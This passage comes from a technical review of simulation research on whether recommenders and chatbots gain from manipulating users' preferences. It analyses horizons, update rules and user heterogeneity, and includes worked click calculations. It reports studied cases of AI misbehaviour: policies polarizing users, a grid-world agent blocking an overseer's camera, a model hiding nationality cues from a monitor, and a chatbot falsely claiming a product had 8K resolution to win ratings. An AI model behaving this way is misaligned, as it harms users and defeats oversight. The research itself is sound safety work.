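It did the reverse with right-wing users, so it had not simply learned to push everyone to the left. At the average polarization factor, seven or eight opposing items raise a strong partisan's click probability from 0.4 to about 0.6, the same shift as in the running example.

The update rule doesn't apply to centrist users, and the policy showed them the three sources roughly in proportion to their initial tastes. They serve as a control group, since the same policy polarized only the users it could influence. But showing sources in these proportions earns 0.3 clicks per step from a centrist, while showing only centrist items would earn 0.4, so the policy either often failed to identify these users or was still some way from optimal.

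The same three phases appeared with the four user types left out of training, including extreme right-wingers and right-wingers who dislike centrist content. Many of these users would be hard for a recommender to distinguish from the training users by click counts alone.

### A crude rival with similar reward

Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the learned policy with a simple baseline that recommends at random for the first third of the interaction and then always uses the source with the highest click rate so far. The two earned similar total rewards. The researchers think this makes the result more worrying, because training repeatedly converged on the polarizing policy even though a relatively safe one was available.

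However, the baseline is less safe than it looks, because its ten random recommendations include an average of 3.3 from the opposing side, enough to raise a strong partisan's click probability from 0.4 to about 0.48. A rough calculation from the published parameters gives both policies between 11 and 12 clicks with such a user. A policy given the user's strong left-wing position from the start could get about 14.8 clicks by showing 11 right-wing items followed by 19 left-wing ones, compared with 12 for showing only left-wing items. The simulated users therefore create an incentive to polarize, but the learned policy gains little from it, partly because it takes so long to identify the user's position.

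The researchers' own definition also calls for training again with the effect on preferences switched off, here by setting *p* to 1, rather than comparing rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue instead from the pattern of recommendations. Their inference is reasonable, because once a policy has identified a left-wing user, only the backfire rule gives it an incentive to show mostly right-wing items. The control would still help measure how much of the pattern comes from imperfect training.

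### What the result owes to backfire

If recommendations had no effect on preferences, the profiling and satisfying phases would remain, but the polarizing phase between them would disappear. Only the polarizing phase is evidence of manipulation, because profiling and satisfying are ordinary good service to an unfamiliar user.

Attraction would also remove the middle phase, but for a different reason. Suppose each item raised the user's click probability for its own source by the same percentage, up to the same cap. For a user whose tastes the policy knows, the source with the highest initial click probability would then be the best choice at every step. Left-wing users would see left-wing items and become more partisan, much as the jazz listener comes to like jazz more. The policy would not be exploiting tampering, because it would recommend the same items to a user whose tastes never changed.

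The running example shows the difference if backfire is replaced with a rule under which five items in a row of one kind raise the click probability for that kind by 0.2. Serving the user's current preferences then earns 5 × 0.4 + 25 × 0.6 = 17 clicks. Opening with five opposing items earns only 14.5, because the policy wastes five steps and still needs five preferred items to produce the useful shift. Of the 17 clicks, 5 come from the change in the user, though the policy gave up no clicks to cause it.

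Under attraction, a policy has a reason to give up early clicks only if the user would eventually respond better to something else. In the example, converting a user to opposing items is worthwhile only if the converted user would click on those items with a probability above 0.66. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe hypothetical cases of this kind. In one, posts about a certain singer attract unusually high engagement, so a recommender shows them to uninterested users to turn some of those users into fans. Their general argument that tampering is learnable requires only that recommendations affect later preferences in some way, that reward depends on the user's behavior, and that the system plans ahead, so it doesn't depend on backfire either.

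Other models combine elements of both rules. Under biased assimilation, users accept content that agrees with their beliefs and reject content that does not. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) reports that earlier work on such users found the recommender's task trivial once it has learned what type of content they like. The paper's own model uses attraction and a recommender that treats preferences as static. The more this recommender favored items it already rated highly, the more it could polarize its users. The polarization was a by-product, since the recommender was not designed to change their preferences.

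Evidence for backfire in real people is mixed. Kasirzadeh and Evans took their rule from a 2018 field study by Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization. Kasirzadeh and Evans call their version a significant simplification and did not intend it to be accurate. In a later field experiment, Levy (2021) offered Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets. People who saw more news from the other side came to view the opposing party less negatively, which is the opposite of backfire, but their political opinions did not measurably change. Reviewing related work in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) note that even large experiments on recommendation and politics reach opposite conclusions.

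Even firm evidence of backfire in attitudes would not be enough to support the simulated rule. The rule assumes that a single opposing item makes people click more often on their own side's content, that this effect accumulates over a few dozen recommendations, and that it does not fade. A study of political attitudes doesn't measure any of these things. Until someone does, backfire is best treated as one setting among several, and reports of a finding that appears only under backfire should state that condition prominently.

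### Trajectories under rules from psychology

Curmei and colleagues compared mere exposure, operant conditioning and hedonic adaptation in the same simulator. In the simplest version, 1,000 items and the user's initial preferences are random points on a plane. The recommender estimates the user's preferences from their ratings and chooses items in one of four ways: at random, always the same item, always the item with the highest estimated rating ("greedy"), or with a probability that rises with the estimated rating ("softmax").

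Under mere exposure with α = 0.1, users' preferences move towards the recommended content whether or not they rate it highly. A constant or greedy recommender draws their preferences to a single item and keeps them there. A softmax recommender moves them around the plane. Random recommendations pull them in all directions, so they shrink towards zero, leaving users with no strong tastes. If a study of such users takes random recommendations as its reference policy, its "natural" user has lost most of their original preferences.

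Operant conditioning produces cycles in the user's preferences. A greedy recommender finds an item the user likes, the user is pleasantly surprised, and their preference for it grows. Their expectations then rise until the item no longer exceeds them. A slightly worse rating now disappoints the user and weakens the preference, which lowers the next rating and disappoints them again. The recommender keeps showing the same item until the user has almost no preferences left. Eventually expectations fall far enough for something else to surprise the user, and the cycle starts again.

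Adding weak hedonic adaptation (α = 0.01) to the other rules kept users closer to the baseline, but they still wandered under mere exposure and oscillated under operant conditioning.

These patterns mostly persist when the recommender knows the user's preferences exactly. Curmei and colleagues also combined mere exposure with operant conditioning. At one setting the user behaved much as under mere exposure alone, but when they halved the strength of mere exposure, the oscillations returned. A researcher who includes both effects can therefore get either pattern by halving or doubling one parameter, and the psychological literature does not establish the parameters that precisely.

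These simulations did not train a policy to exploit users, but one hand-written policy shows that exploitation can improve the metrics. For users with fixed preferences, softmax provably gives the best possible trade-off between average rating and variety of recommendations. The researchers compared it with a "persistent" recommender, which shows only items in the direction the user has just moved and so keeps them moving. With fixed preferences, this recommender did worse than softmax. Under mere exposure, it did better on both ratings and variety, so both metrics can improve when a recommender is designed to change people's tastes. A study that tested the two only on users with fixed preferences would find no advantage to steering.

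None of these rules has been fitted to data from a real recommender. Curmei and colleagues present them as examples of a method in which researchers start from a documented psychological effect, write it as a formula, derive predictions from simulations and check those predictions against behavior. They use the same approach to criticize other models, including one in which repeated recommendations make preferences grow without limit, which doesn't happen in real people. Their own version of operant conditioning may also fail the check, because they know of no psychological evidence for the oscillations it predicts.

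### When the induced shift fades

In the running example, the shift in the user's click probability is permanent. Adding hedonic adaptation makes the extra 0.2 fade. If it loses a fraction *d* of its remaining size at each step, the return over the last 25 steps is

0.2 × [1 + (1 − *d*) + (1 − *d*)² + … + (1 − *d*)²⁴] = 0.2 × [1 − (1 − *d*)²⁵]/*d*.

With no fading, the return on investing is 5 clicks. With 10% fading per step, the return falls to about 1.86 clicks, which is still more than the 1.5 clicks given up to invest. At 20%, it falls to about 1.0, a net loss. The break-even rate is about 13%.

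| Update rule | Serve the user as they are | Invest first |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 12.0 | 10.5 |
| Attraction | 17.0 | 14.5 |
| Backfire, permanent | 12.0 | 15.5 |
| Backfire, fading 10% a step | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| Backfire, fading 20% a step | 12.0 | 11.5 |

At 10%, the gain has shrunk from 3.5 clicks to less than 0.4, which makes it even easier for a learning algorithm to miss.

The calculation compares only policies that invest once. A policy might also renew the shift as it fades, and the result then depends on how the user responds the second time. If every renewal takes another five opposing items, a second investment at 10% fading turns a gain of almost 0.4 clicks into a loss of about 0.4. If one opposing item is instead enough to restore the full shift in a user who has already moved, a policy at 20% fading could invest at the start and then add three single opposing items at roughly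 even intervals. It would lose 1.5 + 3 × 0.3 = 2.4 clicks and gain about 2.8, so manipulation would increase total clicks at a rate of fading where a single investment does not. Finding no gain from a one-time investment therefore doesn't establish that the incentive to manipulate is gone. To establish that, a researcher must specify how renewal works and solve for the best policy.

It is hard to say which rate is realistic, because the experiments that Curmei and colleagues review measure fading over very different periods. People's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points on a 100-point scale between 10 seconds and one minute of listening. Their happiness with a sticker they had chosen fell by 4.5 points over three days. These studies measure how people tire of something they like, which is only loosely related to how long an induced preference lasts. Even with a suitable measurement, the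 researcher would have to decide how much time a simulated step represents. At 10% a step, half the shift is gone after about seven steps, which might mean a few minutes of short videos or seven weekly newsletters.

### What the choice rule can change

Even a lasting change in preferences earns no reward unless it changes what the user clicks on. Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025), in *From Monolith to Mosaic*, tested six families of choice rule that are common in recommender simulations. In five of them, the user's preferences play no part in the choice from the list. The user takes the top two items, picks two at random, picks the two most popular, or follows one of two rules that favor items near the top. A policy that earns reward per click can't gain by changing what such a user likes, so a manipulation experiment that used one of these rules would be certain to produce a null result.

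Less extreme choice rules can also reverse the result. In the running example with a permanent shift, investing increases total clicks only if the user's later click probability exceeds 0.46, since 25 × 0.06 equals the 1.5 clicks lost at first. If the click probability levels off below 0.46, perhaps because the user never has time to open more than 45% of what they see, investing reduces total clicks however strongly their preferences have moved. Overlooking half of all items halves both the initial loss and the later gain, so investing still increases total clicks. The effect of changing the choice rule therefore depends on whether it changes the loss and the gain by the same proportion.

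Whether manipulation succeeds also depends on how often users choose without the recommender. In Barlacchi and colleagues' simulator, users follow the recommender with a fixed probability and otherwise choose from items they already know. If the user in the running example followed recommendations half the time, they would follow five opposing recommendations in a row in only one of 32 attempts, so the plan would usually fail.

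The film study by Ungruh and colleagues shows how much the choice rule can affect simulated consumption, although it doesn't concern manipulation. The researchers simulated two years of film choices by 2,461 real users, with five recommenders and 14 settings of the choice rules, and compared the results with what those users watched. One rule, which weakly favors items near the top of the list, was the best at reproducing specific films under three of the five recommenders. But it also gave the worst match to users' genres more often than any other rule, for 33% to 70% of users depending on the recommender. The rule that most often matched genres best did so for at most 25.8% of users.

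The choice rule also changed which recommender scored higher. Under the rule that was best at reproducing specific films, a personalized recommender matched at least one real choice in 4.2% of the simulated 30-day periods, against 3.7% for a list of the most popular films. Under the rule that was best at reproducing genres, the popular list was slightly ahead, with 2.3% against 2.1%. These gaps are small, and the researchers did not test whether the reversal was statistically reliable. Still, it shows how a conclusion about which recommender serves users better can depend on how the simulated users are assumed to choose.

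Ungruh and colleagues found that giving each user their own best-fitting rule improved the average genre match only slightly, for example from 0.873 to 0.878 on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of that gain may be overfitting, because they chose each user's rule using the same two years of viewing they scored it on.

Barlacchi and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Zeng and colleagues in which replacing a standard choice model with one of bounded rationality also significantly altered the predicted diversity of consumption. By contrast, Anwar and colleagues got qualitatively the same results when their simulated users estimated an item's value with a small neural network instead of a linear formula. But this was a mild change, since users in both versions combine the same signals and pick the item with the highest estimate. It gives little assurance that the results would hold for users who simply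 take whatever is at the top of the list.

### Why clicks cannot settle the matter

Fitting these rules to real clicks may not show which ones are right, because clicks depend on the choice rule and the update rule together, and different pairs of rules can produce the same clicks.

In some cases, no amount of click data can separate a change in preferences from a change in how consistently users choose. In the choice rule based on e^(β*u·x*), preferences *u* and consistency β enter only as a product. If two users start out identical, and one's preferences become 5% stronger with every item while the other's β grows at the same rate, their click probabilities will be the same for every possible list. A policy has the same incentive to influence both, but a measure of preference shift will show a change only in the first. Carroll and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by giving all preferences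 a length of 1. This convention is sensible, but it means that any change in strength appears in their simulator as a change in β.

In other cases data could separate the rules, but the existing records don't include situations where the rules predict different behavior. In the table for the running example, serving the user as they are earns 12 clicks under every rule except attraction. Records from a recommender that always does this look the same whether opposing content would have no effect, a temporary effect or a permanent one. Yet the predictions for investing range from 10.5 to 15.5 clicks. To find out which is right, someone would have to show real people several opposing items in a row.

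A choice rule that takes the past into account can also produce behavior that looks like changing preferences. *From Previous Plays to Long-Term Tastes* (Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera, 2025) simulates music listeners who favor genres according to how often and how recently they have heard them. Each past play contributes *t*^(−*d*) to its genre's weight, where *t* is the number of hours since the play and *d* is a constant. The model has no separate rule for updating preferences, but each play raises its genre's weight and the increase then fades, so the listener behaves much like one whose preferences follow attraction with decay.

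The researchers tried six values of *d* between 0.3 and 0.8 on six months of listening data from 1,262 people aged 12 to 25. With one of their two recommenders, the average match to the genres people listened to ranged only from 0.594 to 0.610, and each value of *d* was the best fit for more than 10% of listeners. But the value of *d* matters a great deal for manipulation, because a play retains 36% of its one-day weight after 30 days when *d* = 0.3 and less than 7% when *d* = 0.8. It is therefore hard to tell from these data whether a burst of recommendations would influence a listener for months or soon be forgotten.

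A good short-term fit also did not guarantee good long-term predictions. Ungruh and colleagues continued the simulation for another four years. Over that period, real listeners moved away from their original tastes, and younger ones moved further. Simulated listeners also moved away from theirs, but age had no overall effect on how far.

Some predictions differ enough to test. Curmei and colleagues point out that under mere exposure a user's ratings should stay fairly steady while the recommended content changes, whereas under operant conditioning they should rise and fall in cycles. Researchers can also study what users choose outside the recommender's lists. If someone's preferences have changed, they should keep seeking out the new content after the recommendations stop. If the list merely made an option look better, as with the decoy in the travel simulation, the effect should disappear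 when people see that option alone.

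## Changing the discount factor and the length of the interaction

In the running example, there would be no incentive to manipulate the user if the interaction ended after 12 steps instead of 30, or if training gave later clicks much less weight, even with the same user and update rule. Researchers usually call this part of an experiment its "horizon", but they use the word for at least four different quantities.

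### Four quantities called "horizon"

The discount factor and the *episode length*, which is the number of steps before the interaction ends, are two of four time-related settings. The third is the *credit window*, the stretch of later reward used to judge an action during training. For example, a conversation can last 30 replies while training scores each reply only by the user's next reaction. The fourth is the *user's foresight*, which is how much of the future the user takes into account when giving feedback. Shoppers who rate a chatbot right after the conversation have to guess whether the product will suit them, but they would know if they gave the rating a month later.

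Recent methods for training chatbots over many turns tend to use a long credit window. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains an agent on complete conversations with a frozen simulated user, and assigns credit to the agent's replies by comparing rewards across a group of conversations on the same task. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) combines credit for the whole episode with credit for each turn based on the reward that followed it. An early reply can therefore receive credit for something the user does much later.

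An episode length and a look-ahead of the same number of steps can lead to different behavior. Carroll, Foote and colleagues give an example in which staying put earns a steady reward, while leaving earns a larger one once and nothing afterwards. If the episode ends after ten steps, the best policy stays for nine and leaves on the tenth. If the interaction goes on indefinitely and the policy always plans ten steps ahead, it never leaves, because it never reaches the last step of its plan.

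The discount factor can also represent the probability that a user stays after each step. In an endless interaction, a user who leaves with probability 10% after each step produces the same expected reward as one who never leaves but whose clicks are discounted by γ = 0.9 per step. Researchers should therefore say whether γ describes the training method or how long users stay.

### When the investment pays

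Suppose a policy gives up *c* clicks per step for the first *k* steps and then gains *d* clicks per step until the interaction ends at step *H*. With discounting, the loss is *c*(1 + γ + … + γ^(*k*−1)) and the gain is *d*(γ^*k* + … + γ^(*H*−1)). Multiplying both sums by 1 − γ shortens them, and investing pays when

*d*(γ^*k* − γ^*H*) > *c*(1 − γ^*k*).

In the running example, *c* = 0.3, *d* = 0.2 and *k* = 5. Without discounting (γ = 1), both sides of the formula are zero, so we need to use the original sums. They require 0.2 × (*H* − 5) to exceed 1.5, which takes at least 13 steps. In an endless interaction, γ^*H* shrinks to zero and the condition becomes γ⁵ > *c*/(*c* + *d*) = 0.6, which means γ must be above about 0.903. With 30 steps, γ must be at least about 0.91.

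| Discount factor | Shortest interaction in which investing pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13 steps |
| 0.99 | 14 steps |
| 0.95 | 17 steps |
| 0.92 | 23 steps |
| 0.91 | 30 steps |
| 0.905 | 41 steps |
| 0.90 | none |

Near the threshold, small changes determine whether investing gains or loses clicks. Over 30 steps, investing loses 0.13 discounted clicks at γ = 0.90 and gains 0.16 at γ = 0.92, out of a total of about four. If the user at γ = 0.92 needs six opposing items instead of five, the gain becomes a loss of 0.17. It also becomes a small loss if the shift raises the click probability to 0.57 instead of 0.60. Nobody has measured the number of items needed or the click probability after the shift in real users with close to this precision.

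Experiments often compare only two discount factors, such as 0 and 0.99 in the circle experiment. If the verdicts differ, the comparison doesn't show where between the two values the change happens. In the running example, every value from 0 to 0.90 gives a null result, so a researcher who tried 0, 0.5 and 0.9 might wrongly conclude that the discount factor makes no difference.

How far ahead a policy must look to manipulate a user also depends on what that user has already seen. Suppose a policy replans at every step, ignores discounting and looks *w* steps ahead, and the user needs *n* more opposing items before their preferences move. Showing those items increases total reward over the *w* steps when 0.2(*w* − *n*) > 0.3*n*, so *w* must exceed 2.5*n*. The policy must look 13 steps ahead to start on a fresh user, who needs five items, but only three steps ahead to show the last item to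 someone who has already seen four. A test that uses only fresh users would therefore miss that a policy looking three steps ahead, which would not start the manipulation itself, would finish it if random exploration had already shown the user four opposing items.

### What a longer horizon changes

Earlier researchers disagreed about whether the horizon should be short or long. Some wanted to keep systems myopic so they would not influence users. Others found influence at a horizon of one step or proposed longer horizons as a remedy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects.

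First, a longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If an influence takes *N* steps, a policy trained on shorter interactions can never carry it out, and so can't learn from the result. In the running example, four-step interactions never move anyone, whatever the discount factor. The same limit applies to welcome influence, such as teaching someone a difficult idea.

Second, a longer horizon leaves more time for later rewards to outweigh the initial loss from influencing the user. If Bob does not yet believe in conspiracy theories, he rates the first showing of conspiracy content at −100. That showing converts him, and he rates each later one at +100, so the gains outweigh the loss once the horizon is at least three steps. The researchers prove a general result for deterministic models with finitely many states, where the user has two possible sets of preferences and cannot return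 to the first after leaving it. If the highest achievable long-run average reward is greater after the change than without it, every optimal policy changes the user once the horizon is long enough.

The running example meets these conditions, because preferred items earn 0.6 clicks per step after the change and 0.4 before. But the theorem concerns undiscounted reward. With a discount factor of 0.90, no interaction is long enough, even though the long-run average is still higher. The theorem also doesn't cover shifts that fade, since it assumes the change is permanent.

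Third, a longer horizon can reveal the long-term harm of influence. Clickbait gets more engagement at the next step, but it leaves the user disillusioned and less responsive to later recommendations. A policy with a one-step horizon therefore shows clickbait, while one that plans further ahead shows ordinary news. This was one of YouTube's motivations for exploring longer horizons. A longer horizon doesn't fully solve the problem if the interaction has a known end, because the best policy returns to clickbait at the last step, when there is no later engagement to lose. It may also create a new problem: Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender that stops using clickbait when its horizon grows, but can now discover how to make its users addicted.

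All three effects can occur in a single model. In one of their worked cases, leaving the user alone earns 1 at every step. Influencing them costs 10 at each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. The policy must keep to its first choice throughout. With a horizon of one step the influence is impossible, because the user's preferences haven't yet had time to change. The totals for longer horizons are:

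| Horizon | Leave the user alone | Influence the user |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −20 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

There is an incentive to influence the user only at horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A researcher who tested 5 and 20 steps would find no incentive at either and might assume there was none in between. Carroll, Foote and colleagues also construct a case in which the incentive depends on whether the horizon is odd or even, however long it is. They consider such cases contrived, but a single reversal as the horizon grows, as with clickbait, is quite plausible.

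### How a myopic learner came to invest

Setting γ to 0 does not guarantee that a system will ignore later reward. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied algorithms that change their own future inputs, for example by changing their users. They call an incentive *hidden* if the learner behaves as though it did not exist. Their experiments show that changing the training procedure can *reveal* such an incentive, so that the learner starts to act on it even though the reward stays the same.

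The first experiments used two very simple environments. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best immediate prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. The learner can thus accept a larger error now to get a smaller one later.

The second environment is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous action. Cooperating lowers the reward by 0.5 at the current step and raises it by 1 at the next, so it increases the discounted return for any discount factor γ above 0.5. Always cooperating gives an average reward of 0 per step, and always defecting gives −0.5. A learner with γ = 0 should defect, and under ordinary training such learners almost always did.

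Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best. Each learner still had a discount factor of 0, but its reward at the time of comparison depended partly on its earlier actions, so the outer loop favored learners that had cooperated. Learners in large populations often failed both tests, and more frequent replacement also increased the failure rate.

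A longer time scale only partly explains the cooperation, because cooperation also emerged when the outer loop acted after every step. The researchers suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated at the previous step and is receiving the benefit, so selecting for high current reward selects cooperators. Because of the same correlation, Q-learning with γ = 0 and no outer loop learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. Those runs used specially chosen starting conditions, without which Q-learning always defected.

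The third environment is a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a user an article makes users of that type more interested in similar articles. It also changes how often they return, depending on how much the article interests them. The recommender is a neural network trained to predict which article the user will click, and the outer loop selects the most accurate of 20 such networks every ten steps.

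With the outer loop, accuracy improved faster, but users' interests and the mix of user types also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. Within a few hundred steps, the whole audience was typically a single type of user. Some of this shift is built into the environment and occurs without the outer loop, so the useful comparison is between recommenders of equal accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders trained with the outer loop caused more shift than those trained without it, and at low accuracy they caused less.

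This result depends on the user model. It holds qualitatively if the initial mix of user types is roughly even and users join or leave faster than their interests change. In the main experiment, the rate for joining and leaving was 0.03 and the rate for interests was 0.003, although Krueger and colleagues caution that the two are not directly comparable. They conjecture that when interests change too quickly, the task changes too abruptly for the outer loop to exploit the shift.

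The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so a learner that invests in one set of users leaves the benefit to the next learner. This brought behavior close to normal in the two simple environments, although cooperation still reached as much as 20% with ten learners and an outer loop at every step. It did not noticeably reduce the shift in the news environment, where the copies drift apart, so the best recommendation in one may be wrong in the next.

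### Myopic recommenders with long-term metrics

Ordinary retraining can also lengthen the horizon. Some recommenders predict a long-term measure for each candidate, such as how long the user will keep watching in the current session, and show the candidate with the highest prediction. Carroll, Foote and colleagues show that if the company keeps retraining the predictor on data from the latest version of the recommender, this seemingly myopic procedure amounts to *policy iteration*, a standard way of solving reinforcement-learning problems. If the predictions are accurate enough, it converges to the policy that maximizes the long-term measure.

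In the running example, suppose the predictor estimates the clicks in the rest of the interaction. At first the system always shows preferred items. After the first retraining, the predictor estimates that showing a fifth opposing item to a user who has just seen four will increase clicks. Once the system acts on this, the next retraining produces the same result for a fourth item, because the fifth will follow. After five rounds, the system shows opposing items from the first step. This requires the predictor's input to include how many opposing items each user has seen, and the data to include some users who have seen several in a row. A system without random exploration would never collect such data.

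Real services also filter and reorder their lists, and their users change for other reasons. Carroll, Foote and colleagues say that nobody has studied how far this limits the effect in practice. Still, a researcher who calls a recommender myopic should report not only γ but also what its reward measures, how often it is retrained and how the final version was selected.

### Is myopic training safe?

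The best argument for myopic training is that it doesn't require anyone to recognize manipulation. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging each action by its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The paper proves that, when choosing an action, an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards, while an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent has an incentive to control all of them. The agent can still pursue long-term plans, but only plans that look good to the overseer in advance. In the running example, an opposing item would earn only its low immediate reward unless the overseer approved of polarizing the user.

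One of their experiments varies the horizon. An agent in a small grid world earns a reward for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees the block go in. If the agent first pushes a block in front of the camera, it can get two blocks into the hole and collect the reward twice. The researchers computed the policy by exact planning, so the result reflects the incentive rather than chance in training. With accurate approval, the agent behaved as intended at a horizon of one step and blocked the camera at longer ones. With less accurate approval, it needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all. Even with very inaccurate approval, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without blocking the camera.

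Two further experiments used language models and episodes of only two steps. In one, a model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. Nationality predicted the correct answer in the training data. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the rewritten text, and a monitor failed to catch this. Under the myopic method, its decisions did not depend on nationality. The two methods received the same rewards and differed only in the credit window, so the comparison isolates the effect of that window. But neither the loan experiment nor the grid world involves a user whose preferences change.

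Few studies have directly tested how the horizon affects results with simulated chatbot users. The ten-step runs by Williams and colleagues were too unstable to settle the question.

The main counterexample is influence that is rewarded within a single step, such as feedback gaming, in which a chatbot gets approval it does not deserve. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method does not solve this problem, but reply that one-step cheating is usually easier to detect and that designers should choose steps small enough to evaluate accurately. This reply is weaker when users give the feedback, because the person judging the step is also the person it influences. If Bob rates a conspiracy video after it has changed his mind, showing him the video is optimal even with a horizon of one step.

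Myopia also does not stop a policy from changing users as a by-product, as in the circle experiment. Krueger and colleagues prefer this to an incentive to keep people's preferences fixed, which would also block changes due to good arguments or evidence. Myopia limits performance as well, since a myopic system can't learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues recommend their method for future systems whose plans people can't reliably evaluate, and think it is probably unnecessary for current ones.

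In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead changed the user's foresight. They trained chatbots to advise simulated shoppers who could choose one of three products or none. Only the chatbot knew the products' features. A purchase that failed to meet the shopper's requirement counted as −1, no purchase as 0, and a suitable purchase as up to 1, depending on its price. A larger language model played the shopper. When it gave feedback straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the actual value of the purchases fell below zero. The chatbot learned, for example, to claim falsely that a television had 8K resolution. When the simulated shopper learned how the purchase had turned out before giving feedback, both satisfaction and value rose.

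Farquhar and colleagues object to feedback based on outcomes because it can restore the incentive to cheat over several steps. In their loan experiment, they replaced the overseer's judgement of the summary with the result of passing the summary to a frozen decision model. The trained model again learned to hint at nationality, even though its training was still myopic. They would keep approval independent of outcomes and use other methods against one-step deception.

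Which danger matters more depends on what the policy can change. The requirements of Liang and colleagues' shoppers stay fixed, so a shopper who wanted 8K resolution still wants it when the television arrives, and can then correct a false belief about what they bought. In the running example, the user's preferences themselves change, and they have already shifted by the time the user gives feedback at step 30. Asking for a rating later would not reveal the manipulation, because the user would judge the recommendations by tastes the policy had given them.

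## Changing who the users are and how many are susceptible

So far, every user in the running example has responded in the same way. Real users respond differently from one another, and one policy often serves all of them. Whether manipulation increases the policy's reward then depends on how many users it works on, how much it lowers reward with the rest, and whether the policy can distinguish the two groups.

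### How users differ

Simulated users often differ in their starting preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans's users favor different news sources, and the users in the circle experiment start at slightly different angles. This variation affects which items a policy must show to shift a particular user's preferences, and the policy may need several steps to learn which items those are. Usually all the users can still be influenced, although Kasirzadeh and Evans's centrist users were an exception.

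Users can also differ in how strongly they respond. In the running example, the policy loses 0.3*n* clicks on a user who needs *n* opposing items, then gains an extra 0.2 clicks at each of the remaining 30 − *n* steps. The net gain is 6 − 0.5*n*, which is positive only if *n* is below 12. Over 60 steps, the limit would be 24. A population in which some people need 5 items, some 15 and some 40 therefore has a larger susceptible share over 60 steps than over 30.

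Third, users differ in how often they rate replies. Some rate every reply and others never do, so a policy trained on ratings learns only from the users who give them. If 2% of users are susceptible but rate five times as often as everyone else, they supply about 9% of the ratings.

Human raters also disagree with each other. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, sorted 21 paid annotators into two groups by which summaries they preferred. A model trained on all 21 predicted their choices with 52.1% accuracy, and separate models for the two groups were 53.2% and 52.7% accurate. All three are barely better than a coin flip, and the paper reports no margin of error. Even a clear difference in preferences between the groups would not show that either is easier to manipulate.

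Finally, some users may not be susceptible at all. In the running example, investing in such a user costs the policy 1.5 clicks.

### What an average user hides or invents

A researcher who replaces a mixed population with one average user can miss an incentive to manipulate. Suppose 10% of users are susceptible. After five opposing items, susceptible users click on preferred items with probability 0.6 and other users do so with probability 0.4, for an average of 0.42. If the simulated user always behaves like this average, investing earns 0.5 + 25 × 0.42 = 11 clicks and serving earns 12, so the experiment gives a null result. But a policy that can recognize the susceptible users can invest in them alone and gain 3.5 more clicks from each than it would by serving them.

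Averaging can also create an incentive that exists for no individual user. Suppose half the users move after two opposing items but then click only slightly more, while the other half need 18 opposing items to move but then click much more.

| User | Opposing items needed | Later click probability | Clicks if served | Clicks if invested in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 2 | 0.42 | 12 | 11.96 |
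| Second half | 18 | 0.78 | 12 | 11.16 |
| Average of the two | 10 | 0.60 | 12 | 13.00 |

No policy can gain by manipulating either half of the users, but manipulating the average user yields an extra click. A researcher could easily create this mismatch by taking the two averages from separate studies of real people. The incentive to manipulate depends on whether the people who are easy to influence are also the ones who click more afterwards, which the averages don't show.

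In one simulation, the same recommender had opposite effects on different users. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, modeled social media users who choose partly by habit and partly by planning ahead. Most content was highly addictive for one population but not for the other. With a recommender that maximized engagement, the first population mostly settled into addictive behavior, while the second gradually left the platform for healthier activities. Balanced use was rare in both populations, so average behavior would have described almost none of the users.

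Each of these simulations paired one user with one recommender, which learned from that user alone, so the proportion of each type of user in the wider population could not affect what the recommender learned. That proportion matters when many users share a policy, as they do with most chatbots.

### The share at which manipulation pays

Let *s* be the susceptible share in the running example. If the policy can't tell users apart, it must either invest in everyone or serve everyone. Investing gains 3.5 clicks from each susceptible user and loses 1.5 from each of the others, so it pays when

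3.5*s* > 1.5(1 − *s*),

which means *s* must be above 30%. In general, the threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain. Watching how users react to the investment doesn't help, because the policy only finds out who has moved after the fifth opposing item. By then, preferred items are the best choice for everyone.

Now suppose the policy can first test which users are susceptible, losing *c* clicks per user. It then shows the five opposing items only to susceptible users, which increases total clicks when 3.5*s* exceeds *c*. One opposing item loses 0.3 clicks, so if users' reactions to a single item revealed their type, the threshold for *s* would be 0.3/3.5, or about 8.6%. If that item also counted as the first of the five, the threshold would be 7.9%. A test that lost only 0.05 clicks would lower the threshold to about 1.4%.

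Cues can also be free but unreliable. The policy should then invest in a user with a given cue if more than 30% of the users who show it are susceptible. If the cue is *L* times as common among susceptible users as among the others, this happens when

*s*/(1 − *s*) > 3/(7*L*).

A cue that is four times as common among susceptible users as among other users lowers the threshold to about 9.7%. For manipulation to be worthwhile when 2% of users are susceptible, the cue must be at least 21 times as common among them.

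| What the policy can find out | Share above which manipulation pays |
|---|---|
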